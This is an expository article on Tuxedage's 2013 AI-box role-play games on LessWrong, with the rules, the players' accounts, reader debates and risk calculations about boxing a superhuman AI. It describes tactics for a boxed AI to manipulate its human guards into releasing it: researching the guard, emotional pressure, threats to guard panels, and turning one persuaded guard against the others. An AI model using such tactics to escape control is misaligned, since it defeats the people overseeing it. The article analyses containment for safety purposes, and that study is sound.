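# Tuxedage's first AI-box game and the 2013 LessWrong post "I attempted the AI Box Experiment (and lost)"

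## The rules of the game and what happened in January 2013

The AI-box game, or AI-box experiment, is a role-play for two people over text chat. The AI player plays an artificial intelligence that its makers keep on a sealed computer, and the Gatekeeper plays the guard who can release it. The AI player wins if the Gatekeeper agrees to release the AI, and the Gatekeeper wins if the game ends without that agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, came up with the game in 2002. He also founded LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI, where a user called Tuxedage posted "I attempted the AI Box Experiment (and lost)" in January 2013. The post reports a game in which Tuxedage played the AI and lost. Neither player has published the chat log, so outsiders know only what the people involved chose to tell about the game.

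### The dispute behind the game

Boxing means confining an AI system so that it has only a few, controlled channels to the outside world. The appeal is that if a machine can only put text on a screen, its makers can take their time studying it before deciding whether to trust it.

Yudkowsky set out the disagreement as a short dialogue on the page where he published the rules. One speaker wants to keep the AI on sealed hardware, able to communicate only with its programmers, until they are sure it is safe. The other grants that this might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but says a superhuman AI would make the programmers want to let it out, because the people at the terminal are the insecure part of the system. The first speaker finds this absurd and says a person can always refuse, whatever the AI writes.

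The case for boxing an AI rested on being unable to imagine a message that would persuade someone to release it. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky pointed out that failing to think of a persuasive argument shows only that the search hasn't found one yet. Argument alone was not going to settle the matter, and nobody had a superhuman AI to test, so Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself.

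If a human can type for a couple of hours and persuade a guard who had resolved to refuse, a superhuman AI should be able to do it too, provided the guard in the game resisted about as hard as a real one would. But if a human playing the AI fails, a superhuman AI might still succeed.

### The standard rules

Yudkowsky wrote the standard rules only after he had played twice. For those two games, the players agreed only to keep the conversation secret and to talk for at least two hours. He reports that he still followed what later became the rules for the AI player, and that he wished he had written down the Gatekeeper's rules beforehand.

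The players first agree on a time, a minimum length for the game and a sum of money, which Yudkowsky calls the AI's handicap. The AI player pays this sum if the Gatekeeper holds out. Yudkowsky suggests that the players announce the match and the amount on a public forum in advance. They then meet in a private chat channel. Outside stakes are the money or reputation a player could win or lose in real life, as opposed to the consequences of the decision within the story. Yudkowsky allows no material outside stake except the handicap.

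Once play starts, the Gatekeeper must keep talking to the AI player until the agreed minimum time is up, and may not turn away from the screen to listen to music instead. The players choose the minimum themselves. Yudkowsky recommends that the AI player ask for at least two hours, since typing takes longer than people expect, and two hours became the custom. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a later player's account, describes the game as a two-hour conversation. During that time the AI player can lose only by conceding, so a Gatekeeper cannot open by declaring that any plea for freedom will lead to the destruction of the AI's hardware.

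The game can continue past the agreed time if the AI player persuades the Gatekeeper to keep talking, and a release during that extra time still counts. Later in 2013, Tuxedage lost to a Gatekeeper who had to leave as soon as the allotted time ran out, and resolved to make sure that future opponents had at least four hours free for a two-hour game.

The AI player wins only if the Gatekeeper makes a real and voluntary decision to release the AI. Tricking the Gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question does not count. Neither does a ruse that would free a real AI, such as getting the Gatekeeper to accept the blueprint of a nanotechnology machine or grant a supposedly harmless internet connection that the AI could exploit. This rule makes winning the game harder in one respect than actually escaping, but it keeps the game a test of the disputed claim, which was about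 persuasion.

The AI may bribe or threaten the Gatekeeper within the story, but the person playing the AI may not offer to pay the other player $100 after the match, get a friend to offer it, or send thugs. The AI player also decides how events in the story turn out. If the Gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that the AI has provided one, and both players must treat the cure as real. If the Gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that a week has passed. The Gatekeeper cannot claim that tests showed the cure to be poison, or that the programmers built the AI to kill people, unless the AI player supplies that result or history. The AI player also decides what an inspection of the AI's source code finds, on the assumption that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its own code and disguise its thoughts.

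The Gatekeeper may refuse to release the AI even when faced with a perfect cure and a spotless history. The refusal can rest on good logic, bad logic or plain stubbornness, and the Gatekeeper may drop out of character, but must keep talking until time is up. The AI player may lie and manipulate without the usual ethical limits on argument. Even a telephone call outside the chat, with an assurance that the AI player is being honest, may be a tactic. If a real emergency comes up and the two need to trust each other, the AI player can concede.

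Yudkowsky's rules specify a single Gatekeeper, who has both the physical ability and the recognised authority to let the AI out without consulting a committee. The person playing the Gatekeeper may not ask friends for help during the match. By default, the Gatekeeper character knows the AI project well and knows at least as much as the player about the theory of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky listed panels of several Gatekeepers as a variant for others to try, and said he had no time for it himself. If the players disagree about the rules, the AI player may argue the point, but the Gatekeeper decides.

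Whoever wins, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent. Yudkowsky gave two reasons for this secrecy. It lets the players behave badly, or give in foolishly, without public embarrassment. It also prevents anyone who hears that the AI was released from reading the winning argument and deciding that it would have failed on them. But secrecy also keeps readers from judging the game for themselves, and LessWrong's users argued about this at length in 2013.

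It is hard to say which side these terms favour, because the AI player writes most of the facts of the story but the Gatekeeper can ignore all of them. Tuxedage complained in the September 2013 post *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that a Gatekeeper could type "k" after every message without reading it, or browse Facebook during play, and wrote stricter rules to prevent this. Yudkowsky had never promised that the game would be fair. He saw it as an attempt to resolve a disputed question, and thought that if one player had no chance of winning, that was a legitimate answer. He also called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left readers to decide whether anecdotes were better than nothing.

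### Yudkowsky's five games

Yudkowsky played the AI every time and won his first two games. The first was against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with a handicap of $10, and the second was against David McFadzean that July, for $20. McFadzean knew that Russell had released the AI but did not regard it as proof of anything. According to *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky made sure before the bet that McFadzean really could not imagine even a superhuman AI talking its way out.

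Yudkowsky played three more games sometime before he wrote the 2008 essay. People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out, and he gives $5,000 as an example. He accepted three of these challenges after checking that the challengers could afford to lose the money. He won the first game and lost the next two, then stopped playing. He wrote that he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose, and that losing wrecked him for that day and the next.

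Yudkowsky's record of three wins and two losses is small, and the later games differed from the earlier ones in both stakes and players. In 2002, a Gatekeeper who gave in passed up $10 or $20 from Yudkowsky, while in the later games a Gatekeeper who gave in had to pay a large sum. Yudkowsky's stated policy had been to play only against people who seriously proposed boxing as a safety plan and could not conceive of being persuaded, but he describes the later challengers as merely curious. Either difference could have made his task harder, and five games are too few to separate their effects. He has said almost nothing about his methods, except that there was no clever trick and that he "did it the hard way".

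### Tuxedage against LeoTal

In the game reported in January 2013, Tuxedage played the AI and LeoTal, who wrote on LessWrong as MixedNuts, played the Gatekeeper. LeoTal won by not releasing the AI. Tuxedage repeated this result in the September post, and LeoTal commented under the original post to confirm having been the Gatekeeper and to endorse what Tuxedage had written.

The game probably used Yudkowsky's rules. Tuxedage explained in September that the stricter version came from dissatisfaction with those rules after two games, the match with LeoTal and a more recent one that Tuxedage played as Gatekeeper under the standard rules. The explanation makes most sense if both games used Yudkowsky's rules, though Tuxedage does not say so outright there.

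The game's length is less certain. SoundLogic, who played Gatekeeper against Tuxedage later that year and lost, expressed amazement that LeoTal had held out for six hours. That figure is second-hand and may be imprecise, since SoundLogic had no part in the earlier game and mentioned it only as a compliment, but Tuxedage printed it in the September post without correcting it. If it is roughly right, the game ran far beyond the customary two hours. Unless the players had agreed on an unusually long minimum, LeoTal could have left and won much earlier but stayed to talk.

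The stakes and the exact date of the game are also uncertain. Tuxedage's two posts of September 2013 give the word counts of all four games they report and the sums at stake in three of them, but give neither for the game with LeoTal. According to the posts, the next games took place seven months after that one, which is consistent with a game at the start of the year but doesn't establish the day. LeoTal described approaching the match as a battle of wits for bragging rights, which suggests that pride mattered more than money but does not rule out a small wager.

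As a result, a Gatekeeper victory was not unusual. Writing in September, Tuxedage thought that of the many people who had tried, only Yudkowsky and Tuxedage had ever won as the AI, and then added a link to one further case. In January Tuxedage was playing for the first time, and most people who knew the game would have expected LeoTal to win.

Tuxedage, who had played the AI and lost, published the account on LessWrong on 21 January 2013. Under Yudkowsky's convention, the Gatekeeper announces the result if the AI is released, and the AI player announces it otherwise. Only the result was required, but Tuxedage added advice for future players on both sides and claimed that the defeat had made escape look "ridiculously easy".

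## Tuxedage's account of the loss and the lesson drawn from it

In the January post, Tuxedage wrote that losing had not made the problem feel harder, and that escape was not "merely possible" but "actually ridiculously easy, and a lot easier than most people assume". Tuxedage seems to have already believed that an AI could talk its way past a guard, and to have revised only the estimate of how hard this would be. Tuxedage repeated the claim in September 2013 and admitted that it would be "quite bad" to assert it without a victory to back it up.

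The comparison with what most people assume is easier to defend than the word "easy". A single release disproves the belief that no message could ever move a determined guard. But human AI players rarely won, as Tuxedage knew. The September post tells Gatekeepers that they should win by default and calls any exception "a statistical anomaly". Since the game is not easy for a human AI player, the claim makes most sense as one about a superhuman AI, with LeoTal's near-surrender as the evidence.

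### Preparing for one particular guard

Tuxedage prepared extensively for the game, including by researching LeoTal. The January post recommends that other AI players also find out what kind of person they face and adapt their methods to that person.

Most of the post's suggestions concern feelings. An AI player should get the Gatekeeper to like the AI and sympathise with it, making up facts about the AI's life if necessary, and can also use personal insults. Someone who has just been insulted is unlikely to stay sympathetic, so the AI player is presumably meant to choose whatever will affect that particular opponent. Tuxedage was warier of threats, arguing that people have an evolved instinct to rebel against them, and a Gatekeeper who refuses because of a threat still wins, even though they may be reasoning badly.

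Tuxedage also points out that the AI player may step out of the story and discuss the game itself. The AI player can therefore appeal to the person playing the guard as well as to the fictional guard, but can't offer real-world bribes.

The emphasis on feelings follows from the Gatekeeper's freedom to refuse for bad reasons. An AI player who relies on argument alone can win only if the Gatekeeper cooperates, and in a September post Tuxedage reminded Gatekeepers that "illogic is on your side". Sympathy, guilt and distress are harder to dismiss at will than an argument. In the same post, Tuxedage told Gatekeepers to resist any sympathy for the AI or the person playing it, and suspected that novelists who can make readers care about a character would do well as the AI.

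Tuxedage wrote in the September post that there is probably no easy, universal trigger for controlling people, but there may be a difficult one that differs from person to person, and the AI player's task is to find it. Tuxedage wrote this after a win, but described the winning tactics as refined versions of those used in the previous game, so Tuxedage probably approached the January game with much the same theory.

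This view of persuasion also shaped how Tuxedage understood the loss. If every guard has some trigger, a failed attempt may mean only that the AI player did not find it or ran out of time. After the defeat, Tuxedage spent a long time thinking up approaches that might have won, and later described the game as a race to try as many of them as possible before time ran out. The explanation is coherent but hard to disprove, because a guard who gives in confirms it and the AI player can always attribute a loss to an undiscovered trigger.

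### LeoTal's testimony

The best evidence that Tuxedage came close to winning is that LeoTal, the winner, agreed. In his comment, LeoTal said that treating the match as a battle of wits had been "the wrong perspective entirely". He had known about the weakness that Tuxedage exploited, which he didn't name, but he hadn't prepared for it because he hadn't expected it to matter in the game.

Yudkowsky's warning about failures of imagination does not quite fit LeoTal, who already knew of the weakness. He had prepared for arguments, but the pressure came from something else. Anyone who prepares by rehearsing replies to clever arguments could make the same mistake, and members of a forum devoted to reasoning may be especially likely to prepare that way.

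His comment also gives a reason to doubt that escape is easy. LeoTal was unprepared for Tuxedage's approach and still did not release the AI. A guard who had read his account would at least know to prepare for emotional pressure, and might hold out more comfortably. Such preparation might not help against a much more capable opponent, who might find a weakness the guard did not know about.

How close LeoTal came to losing is difficult to judge, because he had to reconstruct his state of mind afterwards. But he had come for bragging rights and had little reason to exaggerate how nearly he lost, so his agreement that the game was close is more informative than Tuxedage's own statement.

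### The emotional cost

LeoTal called the game "emotionally wrecking", though he thought it had probably been worse for Tuxedage, and he did not expect to play Gatekeeper again soon. Tuxedage vowed never to play again, explaining in September that losing had brought on "incredibly frustrating weird mental states", that the tactics involved doing things Tuxedage considered deeply unethical, and that playing the AI was mentally exhausting. Yudkowsky had stopped playing for similar reasons.

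The vow lasted seven months. Tuxedage first returned as a Gatekeeper, which was much less stressful, and then played the AI again for $20, plus $40 for winning. Tuxedage won that game but still did not want to play another. The September post sets a fee of $300 for any further game, plus $450 if Tuxedage wins, to discourage people from asking.

The distress makes it unlikely that either player treated the match as a casual chat. It is weaker evidence of how close the AI came to being released, because a Gatekeeper can be distressed without ever considering letting the AI out.

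LeoTal remarked that Tuxedage probably suffered more than he did, so he could tell, at least afterwards, that his opponent was having a bad time. If sympathy was part of what tempted LeoTal to give in, the game partly measured how hard it is to keep refusing an unhappy human being. A real guard would know that the prisoner was a machine, which might make refusal easier, unless the machine could convince the guard that it was suffering.

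### From a human near-miss to a superhuman AI

The argument from LeoTal's game to an easy escape needs four premises:

1. A human brought a Gatekeeper who meant to refuse close to releasing the AI, within hours and through text alone.
2. LeoTal gave ground because of an ordinary human weakness, and other guards have weaknesses of their own.
3. A superhuman AI would be better than Tuxedage at finding and using them.
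4. It would also have more time, and more guards to try.

If all four hold, a guard who barely withstood Tuxedage would probably not withstand a superhuman AI. The argument only requires the AI to have more of an ability that humans already have. Tuxedage also worked under handicaps that a machine might not share, such as exhaustion and a dislike of hurting people.

The game most directly supports the claim that a human came close, which both players reported. It also somewhat supports the idea that guards have usable weaknesses, but LeoTal is one person, and Tuxedage had studied him in advance. Tuxedage's own theory makes it harder to generalise from LeoTal. If the trigger differs from person to person, success with one guard is little help in predicting how long it would take to find the next guard's trigger, or whether that guard has one.

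Who plays Gatekeeper also matters. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* argues that the guards in these games have not been the strongest opponents for the AI. It says that people who have thought a lot about strange AI scenarios, and who are unusually willing to change their minds when they hear an argument, are the wrong people to guard an AI, much as the Wise in Tolkien's story are the wrong people to carry the Ring. It adds that prison guards seldom let prisoners go voluntarily, even when the prisoners are cleverer than they are. LeoTal came from the kind of community the essay describes. But he attributes the danger to a personal weakness rather than openness to argument, and a stubborn guard with no interest in AI could have such a weakness too.

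Both players were human, so the game did not test the AI's greater skill at persuasion. If "superhuman" means better than any human at everything, the AI has that skill by definition, but it doesn't follow that the extra skill would make much difference. A near-miss by a human looks much the same whether LeoTal was one good sentence away from giving in or was upset and tempted but would have gone on refusing whatever came next.

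The assumption about time and guards depends on how the AI's makers run the box. The game with LeoTal doesn't provide figures for this, but suppose that each guard has a 5 per cent chance of giving in, that the guards decide independently, and that any one of them can release the AI alone. With a single guard, the AI will probably stay confined. With 20 guards in turn, the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If two guards must both agree to a release, the chance for any one pair is 0.05², or 0.25 per cent, although it would be higher if the AI could use one guard to influence the other.

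### Why losing could raise the estimate

Losing the game made Tuxedage more confident that an AI could escape. The result alone should have lowered that confidence at least slightly, but Tuxedage had also seen how LeoTal responded during the game.

Some invented numbers make the reasoning clearer. Suppose Tuxedage began by thinking it equally likely that human guards are firm or movable. If guards are firm, a human AI player never wins and narrowly loses only 2 per cent of games. If they are movable, the AI player wins 20 per cent of games and narrowly loses another 30 per cent. The AI player therefore loses every game against firm guards and 80 per cent of games against movable ones, so learning only that the AI player lost would lower the probability that guards are movable from 50 to about 44 per cent. But a narrow loss is 15 times as likely with movable guards as with firm ones, so learning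 that the loss was narrow would raise the probability from 50 to about 94 per cent.

Tuxedage could reasonably have reached a higher estimate after a loss if the near-miss was real. Even then, the calculation supports only the view that humans can sometimes sway guards. Concluding that it would be "ridiculously easy" for a superhuman AI still requires the assumptions about its skill and opportunities.

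Other people have less evidence, because they learn of the near-miss only from the players. An AI player who has worked hard and lost may misjudge how close the game was, or want to believe it was close. If half of AI players facing movable guards would report a narrow loss, and a quarter of those facing firm guards would too, such a report is only twice as likely with movable guards. The same even odds would then rise to about 67 per cent. LeoTal's agreement justifies a larger increase than Tuxedage's word alone, but how much larger depends on how far a reader trusts the two players, since nobody else could check the conversation.

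## What LessWrong readers said the game did and did not show

Readers of the January post disagreed about what the narrow loss showed. One was impressed by how close Tuxedage had come and felt sure that a superhuman AI would have won. Another was surprised that Tuxedage had shaken LeoTal so badly, but thought this was little evidence of what would happen with a real AI. Several of the objections and replies below come from other LessWrong threads, where readers argued over the same questions, often with Yudkowsky's games in mind.

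### Whether to believe the players

The bluntest objection came from a reader who thought Tuxedage was more likely to be lying than telling the truth, because Tuxedage wanted people to worry about guards giving in and so had a motive to make up the story. The reader said that publishing the log could make the account much more believable, depending on what the log contained. The reader doubted only that a human could persuade a sufficiently motivated Gatekeeper, and did not dispute the conclusion about superhuman AI.

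LeoTal confirmed the account in the same thread, so if it was false, the two players invented it together. If they had wanted to frighten people about weak guards, a story in which the guard released the AI would have worked better. That is some reason to believe them, although an invented narrow loss would also be easier to believe than an invented win.

Other readers wanted to see a log. One had repeatedly offered to play Gatekeeper if the players would publish theirs, and said that every AI player had backed out. Under the September post, Tuxedage said that releasing the logs was unlikely without "truly absurd amounts of money", and that paying for another game would probably be cheaper. A reader suspected that Tuxedage was embarrassed by how weak the AI's argument looked in retrospect, and suspected the same of everyone else who had kept a log secret.

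Players may have less damning reasons for keeping a log private. One commenter would have insisted on secrecy as the AI player because the part might require saying "a lot of horrible, horrible things". A log could also expose the Gatekeeper's personal weaknesses, and LeoTal said that Tuxedage had exploited one of his.

Some readers also defended Yudkowsky's worry that people would think themselves immune. One pointed out that people who can defeat a particular tactic may think they can defeat the person who used it, even though that person would have chosen a different tactic for them. After pinkgothic (2015) published details of a game in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, a commenter called entirelyuseless recalled this worry and then illustrated it by saying that they would never have done what the Gatekeeper did.

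A reader who wanted the tactics published replied that it didn't matter whether they would work on any particular reader. This reader argued that people accept that power corrupts dictators even if they think it wouldn't corrupt them, and could likewise accept that an argument might sway some other guard. Another reader complained that secrecy can hide a badly designed game as well as a fake one, and that outsiders can't be expected to guess the flaws one at a time. This second reader thought the makers of a real boxed AI would probably train guards on transcripts of earlier games, so a realistic game should let the Gatekeeper study them too. One proposed compromise was for Tuxedage to keep the nine best arguments secret and publish the rest.

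The privacy concerns are good reasons to withhold this log. The fear that readers will overrate themselves is less convincing, because a sceptic who hasn't seen the log has even less reason to change their mind. A trusted outsider could check a log without publishing it. Someone did this for Tuxedage's later game with SoundLogic and reported that it followed the rules. That report is useful evidence against fabrication in that game, but other readers still can't judge how hard the Gatekeeper resisted.

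Some readers were suspicious because they couldn't imagine a fictional chat causing so much distress. One commenter replied that this shouldn't be surprising, since people fall in love over text. Another described an experiment they had heard about from a psychology professor, in which participants played a virtual game of catch with two strangers who secretly worked for the researcher and gradually stopped throwing them the ball. According to the commenter, the participants found this very upsetting even though the game had no real consequences. The comparison makes the players' distress easier to believe, but it doesn't show that someone that upset would agree to release an AI.

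### Collusion and weak evidence

A Gatekeeper might also give in to help the AI player make a point. One reader imagined Yudkowsky telling a Gatekeeper that a reported release would make people take AI risk more seriously and might save the world, and the Gatekeeper agreeing. Yudkowsky had denied doing this, but the reader noted that he would deny it either way. In the January thread, another commenter suggested much the same appeal as a way to win.

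The main reply to the charge of collusion came from a commenter who had also released the AI in a game. The commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky later lost two games for large sums. If he had won the earlier games with accomplices, he would have known that he had not persuaded anyone, and would have had little reason to expect to beat challengers who had thousands of dollars to lose. The commenter added that the losses showed Yudkowsky had no persuasive superpower.

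This is a good argument against a staged win. It is less effective against the idea that a Gatekeeper sincerely gave in to help the cause, because Yudkowsky could have won that way against sympathetic players and then lost to people who cared more about their money. Tuxedage also reported later losing to a Gatekeeper called Alexei with real money at stake, which is similarly hard to reconcile with a habit of arranging results in advance.

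Even honest games may be poor evidence. One critic dismissed Yudkowsky's games as "junk science" because nobody had recorded or witnessed them. The critic compared them to a show by Derren Brown, a British stage magician whose audience can't rule out stooges. A defender replied that Yudkowsky had announced the games before anyone knew the results, which would have made it harder to report only the wins. The defender added that Yudkowsky's record would be very surprising if human guards failed only 1 per cent of the time.

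If each Gatekeeper had a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of the AI player winning at least three of five independent games would be only about 1 in 100,000. If the reports are honest, the wins are strong evidence that those Gatekeepers were less than 99 per cent reliable. But they had agreed to play against Yudkowsky, so their failure rate may be very different from that of guards an AI company has chosen and trained.

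### Playing for money or pride

One critic said that he had been the Gatekeeper in the only higher-stakes game that Yudkowsky won. Another reader, in a list of the games, named that Gatekeeper as Carl Shulman. The critic said he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought that Yudkowsky could not beat anyone with a meaningful outside motive to win, whether money or status, and that his own loss had made Yudkowsky overconfident about the two games Yudkowsky later lost.

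This would explain why Yudkowsky won for small sums and later lost for large ones. But Shulman's own game fits the pattern only if one accepts his account of how he felt about the money.

LeoTal's game partly fits the theory. He wanted bragging rights, which is a status motive, and he did not release the AI. But if pride stopped him, it barely did, whereas Shulman's argument suggests that someone with such a motive should have been fairly safe.

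Another commenter argued that a game without stakes is the most realistic, as long as the Gatekeeper can pretend that the situation is real. In the story, the AI may convince the guard that releasing it would be best for the world, and a real guard who believed this would have no reason to refuse. A Gatekeeper with money on the game still has a reason to refuse, because releasing the AI loses real money and helps only a fictional world. On this view, even if Shulman is right that a few hundred dollars would make most Gatekeepers immune, it doesn't follow that real guards would be safer still because they have far more at stake.

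That condition is hard to meet, because a Gatekeeper with nothing to lose may give in out of curiosity or because the AI player has put on a good show. Asked how the game differed from reality, Shulman said that the high stakes of a real decision would give a guard incentives to release the AI as well as reasons not to. A bet gives the Gatekeeper an incentive only to refuse. Games for money therefore probably understate how often guards would give in, while games without money may overstate it. Neither kind gives a reliable rate for real guards.

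Besides having lower stakes, the game differs from guarding a real AI in several ways that make the Gatekeeper's job easier. In a more recent discussion, a commenter pointed out that the Gatekeeper has to hold out for only two hours, while a real guard would do it as a full-time job, and that the AI player can't escape by copying itself to another computer. The commenter did not claim that these differences exactly balance the lower stakes, but thought that if humans could win as the AI despite them, that was at least weak evidence that a superhuman AI could win.

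### One guard in free conversation

Some readers thought the game tested a foolish kind of box. One called it "a bit of strawman" for boxing in general, because letting an AI talk freely with humans would be an obvious weak point. Another doubted that the weakness was so obvious. Their example was *Blindsight*, a science fiction novel in which otherwise sensible characters let an unknown alien intelligence speak to them in a human voice, though a novel is poor evidence of what engineers would do.

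A commenter interested in security accepted that the game tests a system several people had proposed, but thought the system itself was at fault. The commenter argued that anyone who believes an AI is dangerous and persuasive should, at minimum, have several people present at every conversation and require many of them to approve a release, since a group of mutually suspicious people should be much harder to convince than one person.

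Someone replied that this was like making a five-inch fence half an inch higher, because to a sufficiently capable AI a group of humans is just another system to manipulate. The first commenter thought this understated the benefit by several orders of magnitude. When asked for evidence, the commenter pointed to unspecified real-world security practices, and also suggested vetting guards before trusting them and relieving anyone who shows signs of being persuaded.

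A rule that requires several people to agree need not depend on anyone's good behaviour. The commenter noted that locks or cryptography can enforce it, and that some cryptographic methods are secure even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For example, the AI's makers could split a release code among five guards so that any three could reconstruct it, but two would learn nothing about it. An AI that had persuaded one guard would still be locked in.

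But the persuaded guard could now work on the others. Commenters suggested several ways in which a larger group might help the AI:

- Every new guard brings new weaknesses, and if the best candidate would have had the job alone, hiring more people lowers the average quality.
- The AI could start with the most easily persuaded guard and use that person to put pressure on the rest. Someone who can resist a computer may be much worse at resisting a colleague.
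- It could threaten to punish everyone except the guard who sets it free, and convince each of them that somebody else is about to crack.
- It could make a deal with one guard to harm another, and so carry out a threat while still in the box.

The threat to spare only one guard is most dangerous if any guard can open the box alone, because each then has a reason to do it before the others. If three guards must agree, none can earn the exemption alone, and a guard who expects two colleagues to refuse has little to fear. Group pressure would still be possible. Since LeoTal guarded his AI alone, his game can't show how much a group would help.

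Readers also objected to the advantages Tuxedage had as a human. One pointed out that a boxed AI might not be able to research its guard beforehand, because it would know only what its captors let it know. Under the September post, another reader defended planning the conversation in advance as a good substitute for the superior intelligence of a real AI. This defense seems fair for a prepared script, since a faster mind could write one during the conversation. It is less fair for facts about the guard's life, which even a very intelligent AI would need to get from somewhere.

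In other respects, the human playing the AI was at a disadvantage compared with a real AI. One January commenter thought an AI could imitate a guard's dead wife, which would be difficult for a human, and expected to be "incredibly vulnerable" to this. The AI would still need to know something about her.

### Destroying the AI at once

Yudkowsky proposed a harder version of the game in a comment. In this version, the Gatekeeper can win at any time by typing "AI DESTROYED", and has told friends that they will do so as soon as the game starts. The AI player can prepare one sentence and send it before the Gatekeeper can type anything. Yudkowsky hadn't tried it, but thought he had a decent chance against a Gatekeeper who believed they could contain a superhuman AI, if the stakes were large enough to make him play again. His comment prompted so many ideas that a reader started a separate thread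 for them, *AI box*.

One reader calculated that the chat system's limit was about four tweets, and thought this might be too short for superhuman intelligence to help much. Some length must be too short, the reader argued, because no single character could convince anyone of anything. The same reader expected to lose mainly out of curiosity about what the AI player would say next, and so thought a human opponent with tolerable stakes might be more dangerous than a superhuman AI with enormous ones. Others thought a good opening sentence could be enough to keep the Gatekeeper reading, as it is for a novelist. Shulman expected Yudkowsky to do badly for the same reason as in the other high-stakes games.

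The more important objection was that a guard who destroys the AI without reading its arguments has already conceded Yudkowsky's point. The game is meant for people who believe they can talk to a superhuman AI and keep it confined, and someone afraid to read a second line evidently doesn't believe this. When a reader suggested a script that answered every message from the AI with "AI DESTROYED", another agreed that it was a good security measure but observed that such measures were getting closer to not having an unsafe AI with a guard and a chat channel at all.

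A guard may think that reading one short answer a day is safe but that two hours of free conversation isn't. A guard who refused the conversation for that reason would concede only that this particular box is a bad one. But the objection is right that an AI nobody listens to is useless, and the standard game leaves that out.

One commenter tried to build this drawback into the rules. Several Gatekeepers would compete, each paired with an AI player who could type as many dollar signs as they liked. A Gatekeeper who released their AI would lose, and the winner would be whoever collected the most dollar signs before destroying theirs. The AI player would therefore have something to offer, and the Gatekeeper would have a reason to keep listening despite the danger. In the standard game, a Gatekeeper gains only the experience from listening, so this version would be closer to the choice facing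 the owners of a useful but dangerous AI.

### The 1 per cent floor

In a discussion of Yudkowsky's losses, one commenter argued that his failure to win every game did not matter. If an AI has a 1 per cent chance of talking its way out, the commenter reasoned, no other security technique can make the box more than 99 per cent secure, because the AI can use that chance to talk the guard into switching the other techniques off.

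A guard who looks very reliable in a single game could be a poor safeguard over a few months of daily use, because the risk adds up if the AI can keep trying. If each conversation independently carries a 1 per cent chance of release, the chance of at least one release after n conversations is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent after 10 conversations, 50 per cent after 69 and 63 per cent after 100.

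The total risk depends heavily on whether the conversations are independent. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of guards would always give in and the other 99 per cent never would. A hundred conversations with the same guard would carry a total risk of 1 per cent, while a hundred with different guards would again carry a risk of about 63 per cent. An AI that learned from each failure could do better than either calculation suggests.

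Another commenter replied that the total risk also depends on how often the AI tries. A prisoner who faces execution after a failed escape will not usually gamble on a 1 per cent chance, and designers might build an AI that would not gamble either. The first commenter answered that desperate people do take such chances when they have no better option, and gave the example of a man who had escaped from a North Korean prison camp. The reply was that the designers should try to make the other 99 per cent "fairly good", so that the AI has something to lose by trying to escape.

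Cutting the number of conversations from a hundred to five lowers the risk in the independent case from 63 per cent to about 5 per cent. A second barrier that independently stops nine out of ten releases would reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per conversation, or to about 10 per cent over a hundred conversations. The risk can therefore fall below the supposed floor if the guard does not control the second barrier. If the guard can switch it off, persuading the guard defeats both barriers, and the risk is again 1 per cent per conversation.

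Shulman still supported boxing after losing his game. He expected it to work better on AI systems only modestly more intelligent than humans, but thought it would take few resources and could possibly help with a wider range. He said that almost everyone he had talked to about it at two organisations working on AI risk agreed. Years later, another LessWrong commenter accepted that Yudkowsky had been right about the limits of boxing, but suspected that the argument had discouraged people from pushing for boxing. The commenter wondered whether companies might have waited another year or two before connecting chatbots to the internet if people had pushed harder.

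## What later games and persuasion studies add

Tuxedage went on to play five more games, one as Gatekeeper and four as the AI. Tuxedage described the first two in the September post and the next two in a second post later that month, then added a short update about the fifth.

| Opponent | Tuxedage's role | Time played | Stakes | Result for Tuxedage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fjoelsvider | Gatekeeper | 1 h 20 min | None reported | Won |
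| SoundLogic | AI player | Not reported | $20 to play, $40 for a win | Won |
| Alexei | AI player | 2 h 30 min | $300 to play, $750 for a win | Lost |
| Anonymous | AI player | 5 h | $300 to play, $750 for a win | Lost |
| Another anonymous player | AI player | Not reported | Not reported | Won |

Tuxedage had advertised a fee of $300, plus $450 for a win, so the $750 is probably the total a losing Gatekeeper would have paid.

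Counting the loss to LeoTal, Tuxedage's record is three wins and three losses. One of the wins came as Gatekeeper, so Tuxedage won two of five games as the AI.

Tuxedage's win as Gatekeeper is also some evidence against the claim that escape is easy. Fjoelsvider, who played the AI, believed this claim and wanted to test it. Tuxedage had not prepared at all, and halfway through the game began trying to persuade the AI to stay in its box. With 40 minutes left, Fjoelsvider agreed to stay, which counts as conceding.

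Tuxedage won two of five games as the AI, but five games are too few to estimate the win rate precisely. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 85 per cent. A player with a true win rate of 5 per cent would win two or more of five games only about one time in 40, and a player with a true rate of 85 per cent would win two or fewer about as rarely.

Even this wide interval is valid only if the five games were alike and no result affected the next. Tuxedage chose some opponents by accepting the highest bids, which favours people with money and confidence. The rules changed between games, and later opponents could read Tuxedage's posts about earlier ones. We therefore can't use the interval to estimate how often Tuxedage would beat an ordinary guard.

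### How Tuxedage won and lost

Tuxedage wrote new rules before playing SoundLogic. The Tuxedage rules require the Gatekeeper to give the game full attention and to read and answer the AI player's messages, but the AI player need not answer the Gatekeeper. Tuxedage thought the changes helped the AI player only slightly, and SoundLogic doubted they made any real difference. One reader agreed that a Gatekeeper should have to read the messages, but thought silence should be an allowed reply.

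SoundLogic had played Gatekeeper before and had never lost. Tuxedage, who didn't know him, researched his values and his opinions about AI, then spent a few hours writing a script of 30 to 40 approaches. At most seven or eight would fit into the game, so Tuxedage chose ones that reinforced each other and saved the strongest for last. The script let Tuxedage send arguments faster than they could be considered by SoundLogic, who had to answer and so couldn't wait.

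About halfway through, Tuxedage dropped one approach and improvised another. SoundLogic said afterwards that he would have been close to giving in if Tuxedage had kept up the pressure. SoundLogic still released the AI later, before Tuxedage had used the approaches held in reserve.

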